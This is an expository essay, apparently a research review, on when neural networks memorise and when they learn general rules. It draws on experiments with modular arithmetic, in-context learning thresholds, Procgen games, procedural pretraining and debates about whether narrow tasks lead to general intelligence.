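| Dataset well below the critical size | Memorisation, even if the network already knew the rule | Varma and colleagues, modular arithmetic |
| Dataset just large enough | Memorisation first, then the rule after long training | Power and colleagues, modular arithmetic |
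| Dataset far above the critical size | The rule, with little or no delay | Song and Ye, modular division |
| Training equations that all share one answer | Memorisation | Tian, proof for a simple network |
| A rule the network finds hard to learn | Memorisation, even with most of the table | Power and colleagues, one polynomial |
| Weight decay, with enough data | The rule | Nanda and colleagues, modular addition |
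| A larger network | Earlier memorisation, but also better new images | Marion and Wu, CIFAR-10 generators |
| Longer training of a classifier with weight decay and enough data | The rule | Varma and colleagues, modular addition |
| Longer training of an image generator | Memorisation | Bonnaire and colleagues, diffusion models |

A network that learns the rule instead of memorising has still learned a rule for only one task. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) describes the circular method as elegant but specific to modular addition. A network that groks addition modulo 113 has learned only to fill in the rest of that table. Weight decay shrinks any weights that don't help with the training task, so it would remove circuits for other tasks along with the memorised answers.

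## How many tasks must training contain before a network learns how to learn?

Large language models can often pick up an unfamiliar task from a few examples in the input, with no change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. A general intelligence would need something like it, since it has to learn tasks that its training didn't include. A network that groks modular addition can't learn a different operation this way.

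To see why SGD might produce this ability, suppose every task is to label handwritten digits, but each task shuffles the ten labels differently. Every 3 is labelled 7 in one task and 0 in another. Each input contains some labelled digits from one task, followed by a new digit to label.

There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible shuffles, so storing one takes log₂ 3,628,800 ≈ 21.8 bits. A network could store every shuffle in its training data and use the labelled digits only to recognise which one applies. Ten shuffles take 218 bits, 8,192 take about 179,000, and the full set takes 79 million. The alternative is to find the labelled digit that looks most like the new one and copy its label. This procedure stays the same length however many tasks there are, and it works on shuffles that never appeared in training. If storing one task takes b bits and the procedure takes G bits, the two cost the same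 when the number of tasks is:

K = G / b

Above this number of tasks, learning the general procedure takes less of the network's capacity than memorising each task. The reasoning is similar to that for the critical dataset size in modular arithmetic, but with whole tasks instead of single equations.

But storing the tasks also lets a network predict better when the input contains few examples. If only 8,192 shuffles are possible, a network that has stored them all needs 13 bits of evidence to identify the right one, while a network that has stored none needs 21.8 bits. This matters because the training loss measures how good the predictions are, not how short the program is. We need experiments to find out which solution SGD reaches.

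### Thousands of tasks from one set of digits

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, generated a huge number of tasks from small image datasets such as MNIST. For each task k, they chose a random matrix A_k and a random reordering ρ_k of the ten labels, then applied both to the whole dataset:

task k = all pairs (A_k x, ρ_k(y)), for images x with labels y

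Multiplying an image by A_k replaces each pixel with a random mixture of all the pixels. The result looks like static to a person, but two similar digits usually stay similar after the same scrambling, so the task is still learnable.

The researchers trained a transformer on sequences of 100 examples, each from a single task. The model had to predict each label from the preceding examples, and training minimised the sum of the cross-entropy losses. They then tested it on new scramblings with its weights frozen, so any improvement over the course of a sequence had to come from the examples in the input.

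As they increased the number of training tasks, the behaviour of the trained network went through three phases:

| Number of training tasks | Tasks from training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Accurate from the first example, with no improvement from later ones | Fails |
| Intermediate | Improves as the examples reveal which task it is | Fails |
| Large | Improves with more examples | Improves with more examples |

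The network needed at least 8,192 (2¹³) tasks to reach the last phase. In separate runs with a smaller transformer, the change began at around 6,000 tasks. Near that number, runs that differed only in their random seed produced networks that either memorised or generalised, with almost none in between.

Network size mattered too, since small transformers didn't learn new tasks however many they trained on. But larger networks still needed examples in the input. When Kirsch and colleagues trained ordinary networks that received one scrambled image at a time, larger ones could fit proportionally more tasks, but none generalised to new tasks, a limitation shared by a CIFAR-10 classifier.

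The best predictor of how well a design learned in context was the amount of memory it had for storing earlier inputs. The number of weights was also a poor guide here. A transformer keeps information about every earlier example, whereas an older design called an LSTM compresses them all into a state of fixed size. After 99 examples of a new MNIST task, the transformer labelled 74% of digits correctly and the LSTM 25%.

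Even with enough tasks, a network can take a long time to reach the general procedure. In one run with 65,536 tasks, the loss barely moved for about 35,000 steps and then fell sharply. Performance on new tasks got slightly worse during the plateau, which suggests that the network was memorising small regularities in its training tasks. More tasks made the plateau longer, and some runs had not left it when training ended at 50,000 steps. Larger batches shortened it. Using the same label order for part of every batch removed it, apparently because this gave the network something easy to learn first. This bears on Ngo's second question, about how straightforward the path is, because a small change to the mix of tasks replaced the plateau with a steady fall in loss.

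### The threshold in a problem with a known best answer

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses a problem where the best possible prediction can be calculated, which nobody can do for scrambled digits. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The network receives up to 16 examples of inputs x with outputs y = w·x plus random noise, and has to predict the output for each new x. Training uses a fixed set of M hidden lists, but the inputs and noise are always new.

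Two formulas describe the ideal memoriser and the ideal general learner. The memoriser averages the M stored lists, giving each one a weight that falls rapidly with its errors on the examples so far:

weight of task i ∝ exp(−(sum of squared errors) / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25. The general learner uses ridge regression, a standard method that fits w to the examples directly and shrinks it slightly towards zero:

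w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X holds the example inputs, one per row, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose each task has the form y = wx, and training contained only w = 2 and w = −1. The new task is w = 1, and the input contains two examples, (1, 1) and (2, 2), followed by the query x = 3. The squared errors on the examples total 5 for w = 2 and 20 for w = −1, so the memoriser puts almost all its weight on w = 2 and predicts 6. Ridge regression estimates w as 5/5.25 ≈ 0.95 and predicts 2.86, close to the correct answer of 3.

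With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's predictions closely matched the memoriser's and were excellent on those tasks but poor on new ones. With more tasks, it gradually improved on new ones. To find a sharper boundary, Raventós and colleagues kept the tasks fixed and trained on more sequences from each. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), the extra data made the network more like the memoriser and worse at new tasks, while above it the extra data made the network more like ridge regression. A larger dataset with the same narrow set of tasks can therefore make in-context learning worse.

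Several settings moved the threshold:

| Setting | Effect on the task threshold |
|---|---|
| Smaller transformer, 4 layers instead of 8 and half the width | Between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks |
| 8, 16 or 32 numbers per task | Roughly 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 tasks |
| More weight decay | Lower, but with less accurate predictions |
| Extra width or depth in the smaller transformer | Higher |
| Extra width in the larger transformer | No change |

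As each task involves more numbers, the range of possible tasks grows exponentially, but the threshold number of training tasks grew only about linearly. The training tasks therefore didn't have to cover most of the possibilities, which is encouraging for generalisation.

Kirsch and colleagues found that networks that were too small did not learn in context, but here larger networks needed more training tasks, at least up to a certain size.

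Above the threshold, the transformer's training loss was higher than the memoriser's, which is the lowest possible for any finite set of tasks. A perfect optimiser would therefore memorise however many tasks there were, and SGD generalised in these experiments because it failed to find that solution. The network probably had room to memorise the tasks, since 16,384 tasks of eight numbers make 131,072 numbers and a transformer of this size has roughly 1.6 million weights. Raventós and colleagues also compared the transformer with a memoriser that stores each task imprecisely, and the transformer still did better on new tasks.

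The same change from memorising to generalising also occurs outside regression. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports it in several settings, including one where the network predicts draws of balls from urns.

### Generalisation that doesn't last

With more training, a network might return to memorising if that gives a lower loss. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that this can happen. They used 20 pictures of each of 1,600 handwritten characters from many alphabets. The network received eight labelled pictures and then one to label. Three of the eight always showed the same character as the unlabelled one, so the network could copy their label. But each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead store the labels in its weights.

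To tell which method the network used, the researchers gave it two characters with their labels randomly changed to 0 or 1. Stored labels don't help on this test, and guessing gets half the answers right. Accuracy rose, peaked and then declined over tens of millions of training steps, while the training loss kept falling. Earlier work with the same settings found no decline because it stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak.

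This is roughly the reverse of grokking, because the more general method appears first and then fades. Adding characters or making some moderately more common than others slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Deeper networks showed no consistent benefit. Weight decay worked best and stopped the decline for as long as training ran, although the networks then stored few labels or none. Singh and colleagues suspect that the two methods compete for space inside the network. They also suggest that copying eventually fades because a transformer can't match pictures with perfect sharpness, which leaves a little loss that storing labels can remove. They didn't test large language models.

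In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (April 2026) studied what determines whether generalisation appears and whether it lasts. Their tasks were Markov chains, random sequences in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten symbols and its own table of probabilities. They trained two-layer transformers on K different chains and tested them on new ones.

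A network can predict such a sequence in two ways. The general method is to count what followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence. After A B A C A B A, B has followed A twice and C has followed it once, so the network gives B a probability of about two thirds. The other method is to work out which of the K training chains produced the sequence and look up that chain's table in the weights.

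The researchers found a separate circuit for each method. In the counting circuit, the first layer records which symbol came before each position, and the second finds the positions right after earlier occurrences of the current symbol. The memorising circuit averages information from the whole sequence into a list of numbers that identifies the chain. When the researchers copied this list from one chain's sequence into the network as it processed another chain's sequence, the network predicted using the first chain's table. This is strong evidence that the circuit retrieves stored tasks.

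Two critical values of K separated three outcomes:

| Number of chains | What happens during training |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | The network memorises the chains and never learns the general method |
| Between about 94 and 7,000 | It learns the general method, then eventually memorises |
| Above about 7,000 | It learns the general method and apparently keeps it |

The lower value comes from competition between the counting circuit and memorisation. The time needed to learn the counting circuit doesn't depend on K, but memorising takes longer when there are more chains. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gets more influence over the output and receives larger gradients, while the other's gradients shrink. Small differences early in training can therefore decide the outcome, and at K = 94 some runs learned to generalise while others never did. Gibson and colleagues tested this by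 changing how quickly each circuit developed. Slowing the counting circuit roughly doubled the critical value. Giving the network the identity of the chain it was processing made memorising faster and raised the critical value tenfold.

The upper limit seems to reflect how many chains the network can store. It is less certain, because no one can train forever to check that memorisation never comes. The time that generalisation lasted grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², which implies a limit of about 7,000. A second method, based on the fraction of chains memorised, put the limit nearer 5,000. In a simplified model of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that looks up the tables cut the limit by a factor of ten.

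This suggests that an enormous network could store far more tasks, and might eventually memorise a set large enough to make a small network generalise. Raventós and colleagues saw no change in the threshold when they trained their smaller networks four times as long, but we can't infer from this how networks with much more capacity would behave. A laboratory with unlimited compute would be wise to use weight decay, stop training early, or generate new tasks throughout training so that there is no fixed set to memorise.

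### How many levels does a game need?

Reinforcement learning trains a network, usually called an agent, to choose actions that earn reward. Games can supply unlimited experience, but it may be very repetitive. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) created a simple game, CoinRun, to measure the effect of this repetition. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. A program can generate as many levels as researchers want.

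Each agent trained for 256 million time steps, however many levels it trained on. The table shows the percentage of levels solved by the better of two network designs.

| Training levels | Solved in training | Solved among new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The older and smaller design still had a gap of 12 percentage points at 4,000 levels. A maze game needed far more training levels. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of them but only 87% of new ones, and the gap didn't close until there were around 128,000 training mazes.

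Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the test to the 16 games of the Procgen benchmark. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores, and larger networks generalised better. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding more levels also improved scores on the training levels themselves. The researchers attribute this to easier levels teaching skills that help with harder ones.

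They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, where failing a level sent the agent back to the start. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games. Tests with the levels in random order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to the game in general. The agents rarely got past the twentieth level, so their 25 million time steps of experience came from only a handful of levels.

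Later work hasn't solved the problem. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), which covers generating training environments, notes that standard algorithms left significant gaps in all 16 games under the usual limits of 200 or 500 training levels. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) moved agents from 500 CoinRun levels to harder ones. The competing methods it tested failed to represent enemies that first appeared in the harder levels, though its own adaptive method succeeded.

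A new CoinRun level is a much smaller change than a new task, because the agent can apply a fixed skill to it without learning anything while it plays. Researchers usually train a separate agent for each Procgen game. Thousands of levels were enough to teach an agent one game properly, but these experiments didn't test whether it could learn another.

### Outside the family of training tasks

A transformer that has learned ridge regression can solve linear problems it never trained on, but it has no method for other kinds of problem. Even for linear problems, the range of training tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) represented tasks as points on a sphere and varied how far from one pole the training tasks could lie. The test tasks were close to the opposite pole.

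With narrow coverage, the network learned a specialised method that failed on the test tasks. Once the angle reached about 120 degrees, it learned a method that worked everywhere, and this threshold hardly changed with the number of dimensions. On a globe, the region within 120 degrees of the North Pole extends to 30 degrees south and covers three quarters of the surface. In ten dimensions, the same angle covers about 94%. So the network extrapolated to tasks about 55 degrees from the nearest training example, but only after training on most of the range.

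Kirsch and colleagues tested a harder kind of transfer by training their transformer on scrambled MNIST digits and then giving it 99 labelled examples from other image datasets. For comparison, they trained a simple classifier on the same examples with one pass of SGD.

| Test dataset | SGD on 99 examples | Transformer, in context |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 70.3% | 73.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 50.8% | 62.2% |
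| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 37.9% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.8% | 19.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10.2% | 14.6% |

The transformer had learned a procedure that worked on images of clothing and Japanese characters, although all its training tasks came from digits. On the photographs in CIFAR-10, where guessing gets 10%, its accuracy was too low to be useful. Accuracy rose to about 45% when the researchers first passed the images through a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Part of the problem was that scrambled digits couldn't teach the transformer what photographs look like.

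Kirsch et al. (2023) extended the method to control problems in *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* by randomly scrambling recorded experience from reinforcement learning. The resulting agents could learn in context on simulated robotics problems that weren't in their training, such as balancing a pole on a cart. This is wider transfer than to new levels of one game, but all the tasks still involve choosing actions to control a simulated system.

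These experiments suggest that narrow data is a bigger obstacle than small data, because the researchers turned one modest set of digits into millions of learning problems. They could do the same with CIFAR-10, but the variety would come from their scrambling program, and the network would learn to handle the kinds of variation that program produces. It would get better at learning to classify but have no reason to acquire language or long-term planning. Ordinary CIFAR-10 training provides less variety still, because a frog always has the same label.

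## Do difficult single tasks, such as chess, lead to general intelligence?

Chess looks more likely than labelling pictures to lead to general intelligence. People have to plan, calculate and learn from their mistakes to play it well, so a task that difficult might force a network to develop general abilities even from narrow data.

Chollet concludes that solving chess doesn't lead to general abilities, although someone with general abilities can learn chess. Many researchers once expected that it would. He recounts that the AI pioneer Allen Newell wrote in 1973 that chess involves planning, evaluation, complex perception and memory, and several kinds of learning. Researchers assumed that a winning program would need these abilities too. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with a fixed procedure for searching through possible moves. Neither the program nor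 what its builders learned from making it was useful for anything except similar board games.

People had thought of chess, Go and the strategy game StarCraft as tests of intelligence, but each turned out to need only a specialised system. Ngo used this history to support his hard paths hypothesis, that few training environments lead straightforwardly to general intelligence. Deep Blue is weak evidence about gradient descent, because people programmed it. AlphaZero is better evidence, because its networks learned by gradient descent and were just as specialised.

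Ngo argues that researchers have no principled way to reward a network for solving its training task in a way that will also work on very different tasks. They can add more training tasks, but never nearly all the tasks they would want a general intelligence to handle. Penalties such as weight decay discourage overfitting, but Ngo points out that we don't know whether they can produce the much broader generalisation that lets people do mathematics, which evolution never selected for.

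### Buying skill with data

Chollet argues that a system's high skill is weak evidence of its intelligence if its developers had unlimited data, because they can increase its skill by adding examples. He illustrates this with a lookup table that copies the answer from the most similar stored case.

Suppose three numbers between 0 and 1 describe the situation in a simple video game. A program plays it using a table that stores the best action at intervals of 0.01 for each number, which takes about a million entries. In a new situation, the program finds the nearest entry and copies its action. Halving the interval takes about eight million entries and makes the program play better, but it still can't play any other game. Its ability to generalise depends on the method for finding similar cases, which stays the same however many entries the table has.

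One of Chollet's real examples is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

AlphaZero must have learned patterns that hold in positions it had never encountered, because there are more than 10^40 possible chess positions and it trained on fewer than three billion. The comparison with a lookup table is therefore too strong for chess. Some game-playing networks even learn to plan. But the patterns and plans concern only the game, so Chollet's main point still holds. He proposes measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the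 new tasks, and a chess rating measures none of this.

### Does human evolution show that the path is easy?

Natural selection produced people who can prove theorems, although its only criterion is leaving more descendants and nobody designed our ancestors' environment to produce mathematicians. This makes the easy paths hypothesis seem plausible, and gradient descent might also produce general intelligence.

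Ngo replies that our own existence is weak evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, because anyone who asks the question must live somewhere that intelligence arose. Suppose a million planets have animal life. If general intelligence evolves easily, it appears on 500,000 of them, and if it evolves only with extreme difficulty, it appears on one. Either way, anyone who wonders about it will find that it evolved on their own planet, so the observation doesn't favour either hypothesis. Shulman and Bostrom, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, call this an observation selection effect and criticise earlier evolutionary arguments for ignoring it.

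The reply depends on a disputed rule for reasoning about observers. Some philosophers think we should give more weight to hypotheses under which more observers exist. If each planet with intelligence had the same number of observers, the rule would favour the easy hypothesis by 500,000 to one. Without agreement on the rule, we can't say how much evidence our own evolution provides.

Other animals provide evidence that is less vulnerable to the objection, since we could have existed even if octopuses had not become intelligent. Shulman notes in a set of slides that octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved considerable intelligence from a common ancestor resembling a flatworm. This suggests that their level of intelligence was relatively easy to reach from there. Human-level intelligence might also be easy to reach, or there might be a very difficult step between a crow and a person. The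 ancestor's nervous system may also have been unusually easy to extend, and we may descend from it for that reason, in which case the other animals benefited from the same luck.

To explore the step from animals to people, Ngo imagines giving a species as many neurons as we have, without adding weight or using more energy, then letting its brain evolve for a hundred million years with its body fixed and no human contact. He expects that most species would get better at what they already do, but wouldn't discover scientific laws. Many animals are too solitary to benefit much from language, or can't handle complex tools. Our ancestors had large groups, long childhoods, dexterous fingers and a need to coordinate when hunting, and any of these might have been essential. This is a guess, since nobody can run the experiment, and Ngo concedes that the thought experiment doesn't entirely escape the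 selection effect. For example, the limited storage capacity of DNA might push all animals away from narrow solutions, and a neural network wouldn't have that limit by default.

AI developers also have advantages that evolution lacked. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that language was hard to evolve because speakers are useful only if there are listeners, and listeners only if there are speakers. A network that trains on human writing avoids this problem. Ngo agreed and edited his post accordingly.

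Treating evolution as a single task has another problem. Leaving descendants may be a single criterion, but for our ancestors it depended on finding food, judging whom to trust, teaching children and much else, whereas winning at chess depends only on choosing moves.

### One objective, many abilities

Predicting the next piece of text is another single objective that rewards many abilities. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* explains this by following a model's loss as it falls, using rough figures in bits per character.

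| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing yet |
| About 5 | How often each letter and space occurs |
| 3 to 4 | Words, spelling and punctuation |
| Under 3 | Which words tend to occur together |
| About 2 | Sentences that begin to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | Passages that sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | Human-level prediction |

Early improvements are large and easy, but later ones are tiny because mistakes become rare. In one of Gwern's examples, a model has to predict "she" or "he" in a sentence about someone called Janelle who likes ice cream. Knowing the right pronoun saves one bit compared with guessing at random, which is only about 0.014 bits per character over the 73-character sentence. Keeping track of whether someone in a story is alive or dead saves much less, because it matters so rarely.

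These small savings add up over a large corpus. An ability that saves 0.0001 bits per character saves 100 million bits over a trillion characters. By the earlier formula n = K/s, that would justify adding 100 million bits to the program, which is the illustrative length used for a general system.

Large amounts of text also make memorisation harder. Gwern suggests that a network could probably memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition. But there are 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers to add. As in modular arithmetic, when there are enough examples, the general method takes less space than memorising them.

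The network may still not learn the exact method for addition. It could instead learn a collection of approximate rules, which can take much less space than a table of answers but still get some sums wrong. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick et al., 2026) cites evidence that language models rely on surface-level heuristics instead of systematic reasoning procedures.

A model that predicted text as well as a person would have to understand a great deal, but Gwern wasn't sure that training would ever produce one. There might not be enough text, or the model might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. These doubts concern Ngo's second question, whether the path is straightforward.

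### What GPT-3 changed

Ngo published his argument in 2020, soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, but it could also translate, unscramble anagrams, do some arithmetic, and pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input. The discussion that followed was largely about how to interpret these abilities.

Gwern objected that environments weren't holding the field back. A lack of good simulators hadn't delayed progress on Go, he said, and researchers still had plenty of unsolved games and datasets. Ngo answered that Gwern's point was about progress on existing tasks, while he was asking whether better environments would bring general intelligence much closer. He suggested imagining that the field had algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times as much compute. If researchers still wouldn't know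 what to train on, environments would become the bottleneck.

Byrnes put more emphasis on architecture. He thought that GPT-3 had a good environment but the wrong design, and that transformers wouldn't be able to reason however large they became. He thought a future architecture might become a general intelligence by training on the same text. Ngo and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued instead that if a network becomes very good at predicting text without learning to reason, that suggests the task doesn't require reasoning, just as Deep Blue's success suggested that chess didn't. Ngo considered the evidence from GPT-3 significantly weaker, and Shah wasn't willing to rule out that larger transformers would learn to reason.

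Both also partly changed their minds. Shah wrote that the hard paths hypothesis had been one of the main reasons he expected general AI to take longer than many of his colleagues did. GPT-3 was general enough to make him think that designing a suitable environment might not be very hard, so he came to expect general AI sooner. Ngo agreed that the environment seemed to matter less than he had thought.

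Later progress has supported that update, at least for text. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) states that the most competent systems in any domain are now general ones, and that the best models at mathematics and coding also know about Roman history and home cooking. This is a reasonable description of work that people do with words and symbols, but it is too broad, since the strongest chess programs are still specialised engines. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han et al., 2026) lists reasoning among the abilities that language models have gained with scale. Byrnes's prediction about transformers looks much less plausible than it did in 2020.

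This isn't a clean test of text prediction, however, because developers now also train their models by reinforcement learning on many kinds of problem. Gwern asked in a 2020 essay whether people would soon be discussing systems that combined text, images and video with planning and practice on thousands of tasks. The answer in an editor's note from October 2025 is "Roughly, yes." Developers made the training environment broader, as Ngo's argument implies they should, but they also made the networks larger.

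The success of language models doesn't imply that training on a single hard task would lead to general intelligence. Chess is very difficult, yet decades of progress have produced better chess programs rather than general intelligence. The range of abilities that lower the loss seems to matter far more than the difficulty of the task.

### Can artificial patterns teach general skills?

People wrote the text that language models learn from, so it already contains the results of human reasoning. It is less clear whether a network could learn anything general from data with no intelligence behind it. Cellular automata are a good test, because they produce rows of cells from very simple rules.

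Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, trained separate copies of a GPT-2 model, each on the output of a single cellular automaton rule. They then froze the main body of each model and trained only new input and output layers on other tasks. These included puzzles with changing shapes, moves from expert chess games, and Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from heaps. If a model did well, the frozen part must have been useful for more than predicting the automaton's cells.

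Models trained on more complex patterns generally did better. The table shows the correlation between performance and how hard the patterns were to compress. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that a linear relationship with complexity accounts for.

| Task | Measure | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy puzzles | Speed in reaching 80% accuracy | 0.73 | 54% |
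| Hard puzzles | Speed in reaching 80% accuracy | 0.39 | 15% |
| Chess moves | Final accuracy | 0.44 | 19% |
| Nim | Speed in reaching 20% accuracy | 0.63 | 40% |

More complexity wasn't always better. The models learned little from uniform and repetitive patterns, but they also learned little from some chaotic ones, apparently because those had too little structure to learn. Shuffling the order of the rows made the models take much longer to learn the easy puzzles, so the way the patterns changed over time mattered.

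Models trained on complex patterns also paid more attention to earlier rows, even though the next row depends only on the current one. Zhang and colleagues think this made the models more useful on other tasks, and conjecture that creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity.

The experiment doesn't come close to showing that training on a narrow task leads to general intelligence. Most models could eventually solve the puzzles, so the puzzle results measure how quickly they learned. On Nim, most never got above 20%. Each new task also required further training. The experiment does show that a network trained to predict a narrow, artificial source can learn some things it can reuse on other tasks, which is more than the strictest version of the hard paths view would suggest.

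Newer work tests whether this machinery is useful for language. Jiang and colleagues trained models on simple procedures, such as removing duplicates from a list or producing balanced brackets, before training them on ordinary text or code. They call this procedural pretraining.

They began with two-layer transformers, to see which skills each procedure improved. After training on balanced brackets, a model's accuracy at retrieving an item from a long list rose from 10% to 98%. When the researchers shuffled the training sequences, which kept the symbols but destroyed the structure, the best procedures no longer gave any advantage. But a procedure that helped with one skill could harm another:

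| Training before the test tasks | Retrieval | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 59.1% | 76.4% | 82.7% |
| Removing duplicates | 18.9% | 53.4% | 44.6% | 93.5% |
| A cellular automaton (rule 110) | 10.5% | 69.6% | 91.0% | 76.9% |
| Parts of both models combined | 94.4% | 80.3% | 82.9% | 99.4% |

In reversed addition, the model reads and writes digits from right to left, so it can work out each carry before it writes the next digit. Training the model to remove duplicates made it much worse at reversed addition. The combined model took its attention layers, which move information between positions, from the model trained to remove duplicates, and its other main layers, which process each position separately, from the model trained on the cellular automaton. The combined model had the highest average score, which fits the general pattern that learning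 a variety of procedures helps more than learning one.

Larger models that first trained on 2.1 million procedural tokens needed only 55% as much ordinary English text to reach the same loss as models without this training. They needed 67% as much data for code and 86% as much for informal mathematics, although the mathematics result took 10.4 million procedural tokens. More procedural data didn't always help. The largest models had 1.3 billion parameters, so the reductions may differ at the scale of leading language models.

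Lee and colleagues made the artificial data more varied by using neural cellular automata, in which a small, randomly chosen network supplies the rule for updating a grid of cells. Every training sequence had a new rule, so the model couldn't rely on memorising rules and had to infer each one from the sequence. This resembles the experiments with scrambled digits, where training on many tasks led to in-context learning.

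The models trained on 164 million tokens of automata data and then on ordinary text. The largest, with three billion parameters, had 6% lower perplexity on educational web text than models trained only on that text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a 6% reduction lowers the loss by about 0.09 bits per token. These models also reached the text-only models' final perplexity after about 63% as many tokens, including the automata tokens. In a separate comparison, starting with 164 million tokens of automata data worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of text.

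Lee and colleagues found a likely reason inside the network. After training on automata, their models had 22 times as many attention heads that detect earlier occurrences of a pattern as randomly initialised models did. These heads help with in-context learning on almost any kind of sequence. Attention layers also transferred best to both text and code in their experiments, whereas Jiang and colleagues found that the other layers mattered more for natural language. The two teams also used different artificial data, so there may be no single mechanism.

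The effect on reasoning was mixed. Accuracy on school mathematics problems, with 32 attempts allowed, rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a broader set of reasoning tasks, with four attempts, it rose from 25.9% to 36.5%, but it did not improve significantly on a coding test. When each cell had 10 or 15 possible states, the benefit peaked at a moderate amount of artificial data. Training on the automata gave the models a better starting point, but the models still had to learn language, mathematics and code from human data.

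### When narrow data isn't enough for a narrow skill

A difficult task can also fail to teach the skill it requires. Michaud and colleagues showed this with a problem about parity, which is whether a set of binary digits contains an odd or even number of 1s.

Each input had 64 random digits and four switches. Each switch was linked to a different group of four digits, and the network had to learn which digits belonged to which switch. With one switch on, the correct answer was the parity of its group, meaning whether the group contained an odd or even number of 1s. With all four on, it was the parity of all 16 linked digits. For example, if three groups have odd parity and one has even parity, the total is odd. A network that has learned the four simple tasks can therefore solve the composite one by combining their answers.

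Learning the composite task directly is much harder. There are 635,376 ways to choose four digits from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Partial progress doesn't help, because a network that uses only 15 of the 16 right digits still gets only half the answers right.

The researchers trained 40 networks with two hidden layers on a mixture of the four simple tasks and the composite task, and 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples. Most of those needed no more than 200 million. When the researchers trained another 40 of these networks on the composite task alone, none learned it within two billion examples. With only one hidden layer, 19 of 40 networks learned the composite task from the mixture, and they took much longer.

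For this problem, the networks needed some variety to learn even a narrow skill efficiently. The difficulty of the composite task didn't lead them to learn the simpler skills, because none of those skills improved the answers until a network had all of them. A half-built planner would face the same obstacle on CIFAR-10. Chess is easier to learn in this respect, since learning that a queen is valuable can improve a network's play long before it learns endgames.

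Michaud and colleagues warn that their task is fairly contrived and that the effect may be weaker elsewhere. Self-driving cars, for instance, don't need to train on a broad collection of text. The extra tasks were also closely related to the composite task, so the networks needed the right components rather than training on everything.

How far this extends depends on what general ability consists of. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. If general ability is a large collection of circuits for particular tasks, developers could build a strong specialist from only the circuits it needs. If it comes mainly from a single algorithm that works across tasks, a specialist without that algorithm might never match a general system at the hardest problems in its own field.

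## Could larger networks and longer training draw general ability from little data?

People develop general abilities from far less text than language models need. So networks may memorise small datasets because of how researchers train them, and a different method might let them generalise much better from the same data.

The arithmetic experiments give this idea some support. Nanda and colleagues' networks learned the rule when training included weight decay or a similar penalty, and only memorised the same equations when it didn't. Longer training also made up for having fewer equations in many of Power and colleagues' runs. Developers of large language models have mostly trained them on as much text as they can find, so we can't tell from their models how much could be learned from a small amount of text.

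### Gwern's catapulting proposal

Gwern made the boldest version of this argument in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (June 2026). He proposes training a network of more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion, on about 100 million words. With 100 trillion parameters, the network would have a million for every word. The proposal is openly speculative, and he describes experiments that would test it but reports no results.

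Such a network could easily store the whole text, so the training method has to stop it from only memorising. In Gwern's explanation, ordinary training leads to the nearest minimum in the loss landscape, where the network has memorised many examples and learned shortcuts such as non-robust features. He places the algorithm that would generalise properly much further away, but expects an enormous network to have smooth routes between distant minima.

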